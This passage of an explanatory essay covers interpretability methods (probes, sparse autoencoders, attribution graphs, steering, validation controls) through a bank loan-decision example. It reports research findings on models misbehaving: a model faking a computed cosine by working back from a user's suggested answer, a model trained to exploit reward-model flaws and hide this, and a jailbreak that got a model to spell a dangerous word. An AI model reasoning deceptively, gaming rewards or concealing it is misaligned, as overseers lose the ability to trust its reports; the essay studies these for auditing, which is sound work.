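The values of −0.5 in the top row are interference, since neither a recipe nor code is present and both readouts should be zero. This is harmless if the network applies ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative values with zero, because the readouts then become exactly 1, 0 and 0. When missed payments (A) and a recipe (B) are both present, ReLU correctly removes code (C), but A and B each appear at half their true strength, and a later step that reacts only to values above 0.6 would miss both. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and every readout is zero. The first neuron is also polysemantic, because it has the value −0.5 for both a recipe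 and code, and that value doesn't distinguish them.

The scheme works because most concepts are absent from most texts. Suppose each of the three features occurs in 1% of texts, independently of the others. Of the texts that contain any of them, 99% contain only one, so the readout for those texts is exact. If each feature occurred in half of all texts, 57% of the texts with any feature would contain at least two, which would collide. Loan files seldom contain recipes, so a network loses little by using the same neurons for both concepts. Real models also have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a great many arrows that are almost at right angles to each other and hardly interfere.

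To avoid superposition, Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which very few neurons could be active at once, but the neurons still had mixed meanings. They explain why using an example with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations that each call for a different next token. If the neuron turns on for only one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and assigns equal probability to the other three, for an average penalty of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it turns on for two situations, the model always splits its prediction equally between two tokens, and the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69. The ordinary training objective therefore favours a neuron with mixed meanings, because the penalty is lower.

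### Probes

A probe is the least ambitious of the tools, because it looks for one piece of information that the researcher has chosen beforehand. Suppose the bank wants to know whether the model registers that an applicant is over 60, although the file gives no age. It runs 2,000 files through the model, records the activations $h$ at the last token in one layer, and labels each file with the applicant's true age group. It then fits a small classifier,

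$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

by choosing the numbers $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ is close to 1 for the older applicants and close to 0 for the rest. For a new file, the probe takes in the activations and returns a probability that the applicant is over 60.

A probe does not need a classifier. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper published in July, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) made probes for concepts such as China. For China, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied the country without naming it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts they studied. The difference is a direction, and the readout along it measures how strongly the concept is present.

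Probes take little compute, but they find only what someone thought to look for. A successful probe also shows that the information is present, but the model may not have used it for its answer. Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated this difference with another reading tool. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages in languages such as Spanish, without naming the language, and had it either continue the passage or name a famous author who wrote in that language. They could read the word "Spanish" from the activations in both tasks. When they swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model's choice of author changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Similarly, a probe that detects age in the bank's files is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that age affected a verdict.

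### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder does not require the researcher to name the concepts first. It is a second network, which takes in activations from the language model and rewrites them as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary that it learns during its own training. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder computes the strength $f_i$ of each feature from the activations $x$, and a decoder adds the features up again:

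$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, the $b$ terms are constants, and training sets all of these along with the encoder weights $W_e$. The training objective, or loss, has two parts:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The left-hand part penalises a poor reconstruction, and the right-hand part penalises the use of many or strong features. The three arrows show why the second penalty is necessary. The activations (1, 0) equal one unit of missed payments, but they also equal two units of missed payments plus one of recipe and one of code. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second penalty is λ for the first description and 4λ for the other, so training favours the simpler one. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions but worse reconstructions, so the researcher has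 to choose the trade-off.

Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations from a model with one layer and 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely. The training does not label the features, so a person labels each one by reading passages on which it is active and judging what they have in common. The team also looked for a single number to measure a dictionary's quality, as the loss does for ordinary networks, but did not find a satisfactory one.

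The encoder is deliberately simple because a more powerful search might find features that exist in the activations but that the model cannot extract. Finding the best combination of features for given activations is, in general, a very hard computation, and the model's own layers cannot be carrying it out.

For one loan file, the output is a list of active features with their strengths. It might include features for missed payments, formal applications and British addresses. The bank could not tell from this list which features contributed to "decline", or through what steps.

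### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is an attempt to supply those steps for one prompt and one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build one. They first train a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. Instead of reconstructing the activations it reads, it predicts what the model's MLP blocks will output. Each feature reads the activations in one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. If $a_k$ stands for the strengths of the features in layer $k$, the predicted MLP output in layer $\ell$ is

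$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell} a_k,$$

where the weights $W^{k \to \ell}$ determine what the features of layer $k$ add to layer $\ell$. The loss again combines a penalty for poor predictions with one for using many features.

The researchers then replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder and call the result a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The test was harder than average text because it left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, but a model that differs on half of these prompts is a poor stand-in for the original.

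To match the original model more closely, the researchers correct the replacement for the one prompt they are studying. Wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the true MLP output, they add the difference as a separate term called an error node. They also record how strongly each position attended to each earlier one in the original model, and hold these attention patterns fixed. On that prompt, the corrected replacement produces exactly the same output as the original, though it may compute it differently.

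With the attention patterns fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product. If a source feature $s$ has strength $a_s$ and its connection to a target feature $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, the influence is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

Suppose a missed-payment feature has a strength of 2 and is connected to an unreliable-borrower feature with a weight of 0.6, so it contributes 1.2. A long-employment feature with a strength of 1 and a weight of −0.5 contributes −0.5. The total is 0.7, and the unreliable-borrower feature becomes active if that total exceeds its threshold. In the graph, every feature is a node and every influence is an arrow, from the words of the prompt to the output token.

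Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes those with little effect on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by the graph by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain. A researcher inspects these in an interactive viewer and groups features with similar meanings by hand, so the diagrams in published papers also depend on human judgement.

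### Steering and ablation

Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers change the original model's activations and see what happens to the output. Steering adds a feature's direction $v$ to the activations with a chosen strength $\alpha$. Ablation removes whatever part of the activations lies along that direction. With $v$ of length 1, the two operations are

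$$h' = h + \alpha v \qquad \text{and} \qquad h' = h - (v \cdot h)\, v.$$

The researcher supplies a prompt, a direction and a strength, and gets back new output probabilities. If ablating the unreliable-borrower feature lowered the probability of "decline" from 0.73 to 0.30, that would show the feature had a causal effect on the verdict.

When directions overlap, ablating one can also change the readout for another. In the two-neuron example with missed payments and a recipe both present, ablating the missed-payment direction changes the activations from (0.5, 0.87) to (0, 0.87), which raises the readout for the recipe from 0.5 to 0.75. Careful researchers therefore compare the result of an ablation with the results of equally large changes in random directions. The strength of an intervention also affects what it shows. To turn a request for an antonym into a request for a synonym, Anthropic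 researchers had to add the synonym features at six times their natural level. An effect at that level shows that the features can influence the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much they normally do.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a transcoder with 30 million features to build attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have worked out the state first, or memorised a sentence that linked the two cities.

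The graph starts from the words of the prompt. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, although the word "Texas" isn't in the prompt. Separately, the word "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital city. The Texas and capital features then both activate features for the answer "Austin". The graph also has arrows that run directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

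They then tested the graph on the original model by pushing each group of features below zero. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. In the strongest test, they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The changed answers are better evidence than the changes in other features, because the procedure guarantees that features in the earlier layers respond as the graph predicts.

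An attribution graph can thus reveal an intermediate step that the model never writes down. But the capital question is much simpler than a loan decision because it has only one correct answer and one intermediate fact.

### What the model did and what it said it did

In one case from the same paper, the researchers could compare a model's explanation with its computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. In the graph, one path estimates the size of the answer, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a total near 92. Another path handles only the last digit. It has a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and this feature favours answers ending in 5. Together, the two paths produce 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

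The researchers then asked the model how it had found the answer. It replied with the method that schools teach, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph shows a similar step for the last digits, but it has an approximate total instead of a carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do them through a separate process that nobody designed.

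The last-digit feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it helped to produce the year 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. A feature identified on one prompt can therefore help to explain others, which makes labelling it more worthwhile.

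In another case, the model had to compute the cosine of 23423 and multiply it by 5, and the prompt mentioned that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model cannot compute that cosine directly, but in its written reasoning it gave the value as 0.8, as though it had. The graph shows that features for the suggested answer, 4, and for division by 5 combined to produce 0.8. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model became less likely to write 0.8, and when they changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to fit it. With planted-cue tests, researchers can only infer such backward reasoning from changes in the answers, but here they could see it in the computation.

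### A shortlist of words inside the model

The 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues uses a faster method than graph-building. They call it the Jacobian lens, and it turns the activations at any point into a ranked list of words. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activations would change the final layer, at that position and at all later ones. They average the result over positions and over a thousand prompts:

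$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t,$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are positions in the text. To read the activations $h_\ell$, they multiply them by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's usual final step, which gives a score for each token. The words at the top of the list are those that the activations would tend to make the model write, now or later, averaged over many contexts. The averaging is important because it separates a general tendency to mention a concept from whatever happens in one prompt.

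One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers the list contained "spider", although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 similar questions with randomly chosen substitutes. The answer changed as predicted in 70% of trials for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

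About 25 of these word patterns are active at a time, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, but they are disproportionately important for reasoning. The researchers split their probes for concepts such as China into a part made of word patterns and a remainder that held most of the variation. When they swapped the word-pattern part for another concept's, the answer changed as predicted in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they also stopped the remainder from affecting the word patterns.

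In another experiment, they removed the ten strongest word patterns at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. On math problems, the removal did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This fits the idea that written reasoning can take over part of the computation.

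Gurnee and colleagues compare these patterns to the "global workspace" described by a theory in neuroscience. In that theory, a small amount of information becomes available to many parts of the brain at once, and a person can then report it and reason with it. They claim that the patterns function similarly and take no position on whether a model has experiences. Anthropic invited two of the theory's developers, Dehaene and Naccache, to comment. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they note that Anthropic was still revising its report during their exchanges, partly in response to their questions. Only Anthropic can repeat the experiments on Claude, but others can try the lens on models with public weights. *J-Space*, a walkthrough on the Hugging Face website, demonstrates this with a small example.

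The lens could help find hidden biases. The researchers applied it to a model that colleagues had trained to exploit known flaws in the programs that rate answers during post-training, and to conceal this. At the start of the model's responses, "reward" or "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even on unrelated prompts, such as a request to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without this training. An auditor could look for "religion" or "neighbourhood" in the same way at the point where a model decides on a loan.

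Not finding them would prove little, because the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, with some extensions for longer phrases. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a well-practised bad habit might bypass the word patterns. A quick verdict on a loan file may be more like classifying sentiment, which the model could still do after those patterns were removed, than like answering a two-step question. In that case the postcode could affect the verdict without appearing in the list.

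### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and they write that even these findings capture only a small fraction of what the model does. A bank cannot choose only prompts on which the method works, because it has to explain whichever file an applicant complains about. Its files are also longer than most of the prompts in the paper, and longer prompts produce larger graphs.

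Some of what is missing is in the error nodes. They make the corrected replacement's output match the original model's exactly, but nobody can interpret them, and no arrows lead into them. If an important influence on "decline" passes through an error node, the researcher can see how much it contributed but not where it came from.

The graph treats the attention patterns as fixed, which is a more serious omission. It shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model moved that information rather than other information. In the cosine example, it shows how the model worked back from the suggested answer, but not why it used the suggestion at all. On a loan file, it might show that the missed payments contributed to the verdict, but not why the model attended to them more than to ten years in the same job, which may be what the applicant most wants to know.

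A graph also cannot show why an expected feature stayed inactive. Lindsey and colleagues met this problem when they tricked the model into spelling out a dangerous word and it did not refuse at once. The graph contained the features that produced the next few words, but it did not show why the features that normally lead to a refusal were weak. They had to compare the graph with others to find a plausible explanation, and then test that explanation separately.

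The work is also slow. Each graph explains only one token. A trained researcher can sometimes spot a key mechanism in a graph in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, but follow-up experiments take more time. At one or two hours per graph, studying every token of a 200-token recommendation would take 200 to 400 hours. A sensible researcher would examine only the tokens that matter, such as "decline" or the "70" in "70% likely". But if the model has reasoned in writing first, the graph for "70" may mostly lead back to a figure earlier in the text, which the researcher then has to explain too. The transcoder must also be trained beforehand, which takes considerable compute.

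### How close the published cases come to real advice

In their case studies, Lindsey and colleagues never trace a real forecast, or a recommendation based on as many facts as a loan decision, from the prompt to the final answer. Their closest example is medical. They described to the model a 32-year-old woman who was thirty weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which other symptom the doctor should ask about, and the model suggested visual disturbances.

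In the graph, the features for her condition and symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure and then the other symptoms. The pre-eclampsia features activated features for other signs of the condition, including visual disturbances. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model suggested asking about a loss of appetite, which is typical of those disorders. A loan applicant would benefit from the same kind of account, with the facts in order of importance, the intermediate judgement and the rejected alternative. The researchers stress that they had picked a textbook case.

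The graph was harder to interpret in a less clear-cut case, a man of 45 who had been tired and short of breath for a month and whose ankles swelled in the evenings. The model suggested asking about chest pain, which helps to distinguish heart failure from a sudden blockage of the heart's blood supply. The graph contained features for both conditions, but those for the blockage received only weak input from his symptoms. The researchers could not tell whether the model had compared the two conditions or simply associated heart trouble with chest pain.

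They also traced a biased one-word product recommendation. The model trained to score well with the rating programs had learned, among other things, that they gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". The graph shows a weak path through features that represent the rating programs' biases, and stronger paths from ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, straight to "chocolate". Post-training had apparently built the preference into the model's handling of recipes in general. Suppressing the features for the programs' biases was still enough to change the answer to "vegetables". The researchers knew from the start which bias the training had introduced, an advantage that an auditor of a loan model would lack.

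## Testing whether an internal explanation is true

Suppose a researcher has traced the bank's "decline" to a feature that she calls "unreliable borrower". She chose the name after reading passages that activated the feature, most of which were about people who had not paid their debts. Her explanation is plausible but could be wrong. The feature might respond to any bad news in a formal document, or it might be active on the loan file without affecting the verdict.

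### Checks that a claimed mechanism should pass

A correct explanation should predict what happens on inputs the researcher did not use to find it. If the feature is named correctly, it should be active on a landlord's complaint about unpaid rent and inactive on a letter announcing a death in the family.

Interventions should also change the output as claimed. Barez and colleagues propose formulas for this. Let $P$ be a measure of the behaviour, here the probability of "decline", and let $S$ be the component under test. Necessity is the share of the behaviour that disappears when the researcher ablates $S$. Sufficiency is the share that remains when $S$ works normally and she sets everything else to neutral reference values:

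$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{P_{\text{without } S}}{P_{\text{full}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{P_{\text{only } S}}{P_{\text{full}}}.$$

If ablating the feature lowers the probability of "decline" from 0.73 to 0.30, its necessity is 0.59. If the feature alone gives a probability of 0.22, its sufficiency is 0.30, so most of the mechanism is outside the feature. A third score, specificity, divides the effect on the verdict by the total effect on the verdict and a set of control tasks. If the ablation also lowers the model's accuracy in arithmetic by 0.43, as much as it lowers the probability of "decline", specificity is 0.5, and the researcher may have damaged the model generally.

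These scores mean little without a comparison. If ablating randomly chosen components of the same size lowers the probability to 0.35, a necessity of 0.59 is unremarkable. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a method with random directions, individual neurons and, where labelled examples exist, an ordinary probe. If a probe that takes a minute to train finds the same files as a dictionary with millions of features, the bank has no reason to pay for the dictionary. The researcher should also run the whole procedure on a network with random weights. That network has learned nothing about borrowers, so finding an equally convincing "unreliable borrower" feature in it would discredit the procedure.

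Barez and colleagues organise these and other tests under five headings.

| Property | A test for the "unreliable borrower" feature |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Compare the influence shown in the attribution graph with the actual effect of an ablation |
| Completeness | Measure how much of the model's behaviour across all loan files the feature accounts for |
| Stability | Repeat the analysis with other random seeds, settings and wordings of the file |
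| Causal validity | Measure necessity, sufficiency and specificity |
| Human interpretability | See whether people predict verdicts better with the explanation than without it |

For changes in wording, they compare the effect $s$ of the same intervention across paraphrases of one file:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(s)}{E[s^2]}.$$

If ablating the feature lowers the probability of "decline" by 0.4 in one wording and 0.2 in another, the consistency is 0.9. If it lowers the probability by 0.4 in one and raises it by 0.4 in the other, the consistency is zero, and the researcher cannot say in general what the feature does.

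Researchers using the framework should report results for all five properties, including unfavourable ones, but the framework does not define a good enough score. Barez and colleagues concede that any threshold may lack a theoretical basis, and that running every test, particularly those with human participants, can be too expensive for large studies.

### Explanations found in random networks

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scan with methods standard at the time. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. A scan measures thousands of places, and a test at the 5% level flags about one in twenty of them by chance. The analysis did not correct for running so many tests.

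*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the inside of models has a similar problem, and that correcting for the number of tests does not always solve it. In one experiment, researchers trained probes on the activations at each layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, to tell positive from negative sentences, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer. The researchers then gave BERT random weights, trained new probes, and repeated this 100 times. The probes on the real model did not do significantly better than those on the random versions at any layer, although their advantage grew in the later layers.

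A random network can pass such a test because it still gives each word its own pattern of activations. The probe can learn from its training examples that the pattern for "terrible" goes with bad reviews, even though the network has no idea what the word means. The probability of a chance result follows from counting how many of the $B$ random networks do at least as well as the real one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that do at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

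Suppose the bank's probe for applicants over 60 is right 80% of the time, and probes on 12 of 100 random networks do at least as well. Then $p$ is 13/101, or about 0.13, and the bank could not conclude that the model's training contributed to the probe's success. The file might contain words such as "pension", which a probe can detect in almost any network. The model could still use that information, so the result would not rule out age bias either.

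Some findings still hold up against this control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also tested whether a small model, Pythia-160m, represents where places are on the map. A probe on the initial lists of numbers for the place names explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. When those lists passed through layers with random weights, the figure fell to about 38%. In the trained model it rose slightly, and by the final layers it was clearly higher than in the random versions. The trained layers therefore improved the probe's predictions, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

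In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same control to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and several random versions of each. For each layer they studied, they trained an autoencoder on activations from 100 million tokens of text and sampled 100 of its features. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read passages that activated a feature and wrote a description of the feature. Llama then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a set of passages were the ones that activated the feature. Researchers commonly use scores from tests like this to show that an autoencoder's features are interpretable.

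The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. The gap was wider for the smallest models. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues, who found that similar scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. The score therefore seems to become less informative as models grow, and the models that people ask for advice are far larger than any in this study.

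Heap and colleagues also replaced the numbers for each token with fresh random noise every time the token occurred. "Payment" then had a different pattern in each sentence, and the scores fell almost to chance. So consistent word patterns are probably enough for a good score, even if the network has learned nothing.

The features themselves did differ. In the random networks, most were active on only one or a few tokens, at every depth. In the trained networks, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A feature that is active only on the word "missed" may get an excellent score without showing that the model has a concept of creditworthiness. The bank would learn more by checking whether the same feature is active on "fell behind with the rent".

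A random network does compute something, and Heap and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder may describe this simple computation correctly. But their result is evidence against treating the score as proof that a feature reflects something learned in training.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

Intervening on a model's components does not remove all ambiguity about how it works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, which can be adapted to lending. Suppose a model has two internal components, A and B. Both switch on when a loan applicant's file shows missed payments, and the model declines the application if either is on. A researcher looks for the smallest set of components that reproduces the model's decisions when she switches off everything else.

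| Proposed mechanism | Reproduces all ordinary verdicts? | Predicted verdict with A forced on | Predicted verdict with B forced on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Yes | Decline | Approve |
| B alone | Yes | Approve | Decline |
| A and B | Yes | Decline | Decline |

The last two columns are for a file with no missed payments. All three proposals fit the ordinary verdicts perfectly, so the usual test cannot separate them. Preferring the shortest explanation is worse, because it leaves only "A alone" and "B alone", which are both incomplete. The researcher has to force each component on to discover that the model declines in both cases, which rules out the two shorter proposals. Ablation can also mislead her, as can deleting single lines of the loan file. A has a necessity of zero while B still works, even though A is sufficient for every verdict.

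Statisticians call a problem like this non-identifiable, because the available evidence does not determine a unique answer. More data of the same kind will not help. In the example, the researcher has only two components to consider and knows which ones to force on. In a large model, she would not know in advance which interventions could distinguish between the candidate explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive searches of toy networks in which Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible mechanisms for the same behaviour. Many remained even after they kept only those that were both faithful and minimal. They found such mechanisms in random networks too.

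*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits, instead of whichever one the method happens to find. How much this matters to the applicant depends on where the explanations differ. If A and B both carry information about missed payments, she loses nothing by not knowing which one the model used. But if one proposed path starts from the missed payments and another from the postcode, the researcher has not yet answered her question.

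Sparse autoencoders add another source of variation because their training starts from random numbers. Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds among their known failures. To measure it, a researcher trains two dictionaries on the same activations with different seeds, pairs their features to make the directions as similar as possible overall, and averages the similarity across pairs. When the match is poor, the bank might explain a verdict with an "unreliable borrower" feature from one dictionary and find no such feature in the other, even though the model and the file are the same. Barez and colleagues recommend separating findings that recur across all seeds from those that depend on one, and reporting both. A recurring feature still has to pass the other tests, because a feature that only tracks a common word could also recur.

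Anyone who has the model's weights can run these controls with little compute. Some controls in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* need at most one run of the model, and 20 random networks are enough in principle for a result below the 5% level. Finding the right interventions in a large model is harder.

### Cammarata's case that neurons are readable

Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, disputes one of the main reasons for using sparse autoencoders. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an American interpretability start-up. In 2020 he co-wrote an influential paper on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. The paper described a neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and other researchers took it as a standard example of a neuron with unrelated meanings.

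Cammarata now thinks that the neuron detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases help to distinguish his explanation from "cats and cars", which doesn't predict a response to a pool table. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

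He argues that most apparently mixed neurons developed by extending one meaning to related cases. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes the example of a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think that the neuron mixed unrelated things.

In 2023, Cammarata's team at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of them have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a much more recent model, he counted the positive and negative values of each neuron separately, as two "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

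The jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, as thezvi points out, because the two figures come from different models and the tools changed. The 70% for GPT-2 XL is a better comparison, but it still depends on what counts as one main meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought Cammarata had defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Several of the examples still looked mixed to Nanda. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit of language models preliminary, with a technical paper to follow.

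He also tested superposition more directly. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, he cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. (The 99% in the title refers to the last layer of modern image models, not to language models.) If networks respond to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated concepts together, each of these ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated things. Instead, each had a recognisable but broader job. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. The result is hard to interpret without knowing what the smaller network could no longer recognise, because a network that drops most of its concepts doesn't need to pack them together.

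Leiphone also reports that the autoencoder features he examined responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, which suggests that the autoencoder was creating some of the confusion it was supposed to remove. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, had reached a more favourable conclusion about autoencoders on the same network, where they split some mixed neurons into cleaner parts and revealed curve detectors missing from the set known from individual neurons.

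Part of the dispute comes from treating polysemantic neurons and superposition as the same thing. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose two neurons store two features, missed payments as (0.71, 0.71) and long employment as (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the two directions are at right angles, so the readouts don't interfere, and the network has not stored more features than it has neurons. Cammarata can therefore be right that researchers concluded too much from the cat-and-car neuron. A network whose neurons each had strictly one meaning could not have superposition among them, but a neuron with one main job and many weak secondary responses could still take part in it.

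A label for a neuron should pass the same tests as a label for an autoencoder feature. It should predict the neuron's activity on new text, and do so better than labels that the same procedure produces for a random network. The second test matters because a capable AI assistant, when asked, can probably find one idea that connects almost any list of passages.

### Labelling the parts and explaining a decision

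Even if every label is right, the bank still has to explain a verdict. Like probes, labels mostly show what information a network contains, not what it uses that information for. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, draws this distinction in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*. A neuron correctly labelled "missed payments" might raise the probability of "decline", help the model write a grammatical summary of the file, or do both.

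Decisions also depend on combinations of neurons. Nanda objects, according to Hindustan Times, that understanding some of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron may do something quite different when it is active together with another. A "recent immigrant" neuron and a "short employment" neuron might each have a harmless effect alone, while a later layer pushes the model toward declining when both are active, and a list of labels would not reveal this. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons are also all in its MLP blocks, so even a full set of labels would leave out attention.

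Labels can still make a decision much easier to explain. An attribution graph made of individual neurons would need no separate dictionary, so the bank would avoid getting different dictionaries from different random seeds. But the researcher would still have to trace the influences and test them with interventions, and she could find several mechanisms that fit.

Researchers disagree about how much of a model they should try to understand. Cammarata thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than a chosen part, because each explained neuron narrows down what its neighbours can mean, as in a crossword. On this view, searching for "deception" or "prejudice" in an otherwise unexplained network is the wrong way to start, since the model's behaviour may not divide into those categories. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, published by his employer, Goodfire, makes a broader case for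 optimism, citing researchers' complete access to a model's internals and the use of AI agents for much of the labelling. Goodfire aims to explain, debug and deliberately design the most capable models, but adds that success is not guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour can be explained.

Pragmatists instead ask whether a tool does a defined job well. A bank might use a probe to detect when the model internally represents an applicant's religion, and send those files to a human reviewer. The probe has to catch files that a simple search for religious words would miss, but it doesn't have to explain the verdict, and the bank doesn't have to understand the rest of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sides with the pragmatists but warns that a usefulness test without a control can also produce false findings. It also argues that both sides need evidence,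 because even someone who believes that a network runs one true algorithm has to rule out the other algorithms that fit.

The complete approach is more promising for explaining single decisions because it could in principle trace any of them, though the quality of its current labels for the model's parts is disputed. The pragmatic approach can give the bank a useful alarm now, but an applicant who asks why the model declined her loan would learn only that her file triggered the alarm.

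## Tracing an output back to the training data

To explain to the applicant why training produced a model that computes "decline" the way it does, someone has to connect that output to the documents, example answers and ratings that set the model's weights. Even a complete account of the computation would not explain this.

### How text becomes a tendency

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its corpus, whatever caused them. Suppose a corpus contains 2,000 newspaper stories about loan applications from two districts, with the following outcomes.

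| District | "Declined" | "Approved" | Share declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millbrook | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Ashford | 400 | 600 | 40% |

If the model gives "declined" a probability of 0.5 in the Millbrook stories, its average penalty is 0.693. At 0.6 the penalty is 0.673, and at 0.7 it rises to 0.696. Training therefore pushes the model towards 0.6 for Millbrook and, by the same reasoning, 0.4 for Ashford. The banks may still refuse the same share of applicants in both districts, because the model learns from what people wrote about, and people write more about some events than others. For example, a Millbrook newspaper may have campaigned against a local lender and printed mostly stories about refusals.

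A loan file contains other facts too. If the model adds up the evidence in the simplest way, the probability $p$ of "decline" follows from

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = s + d,$$

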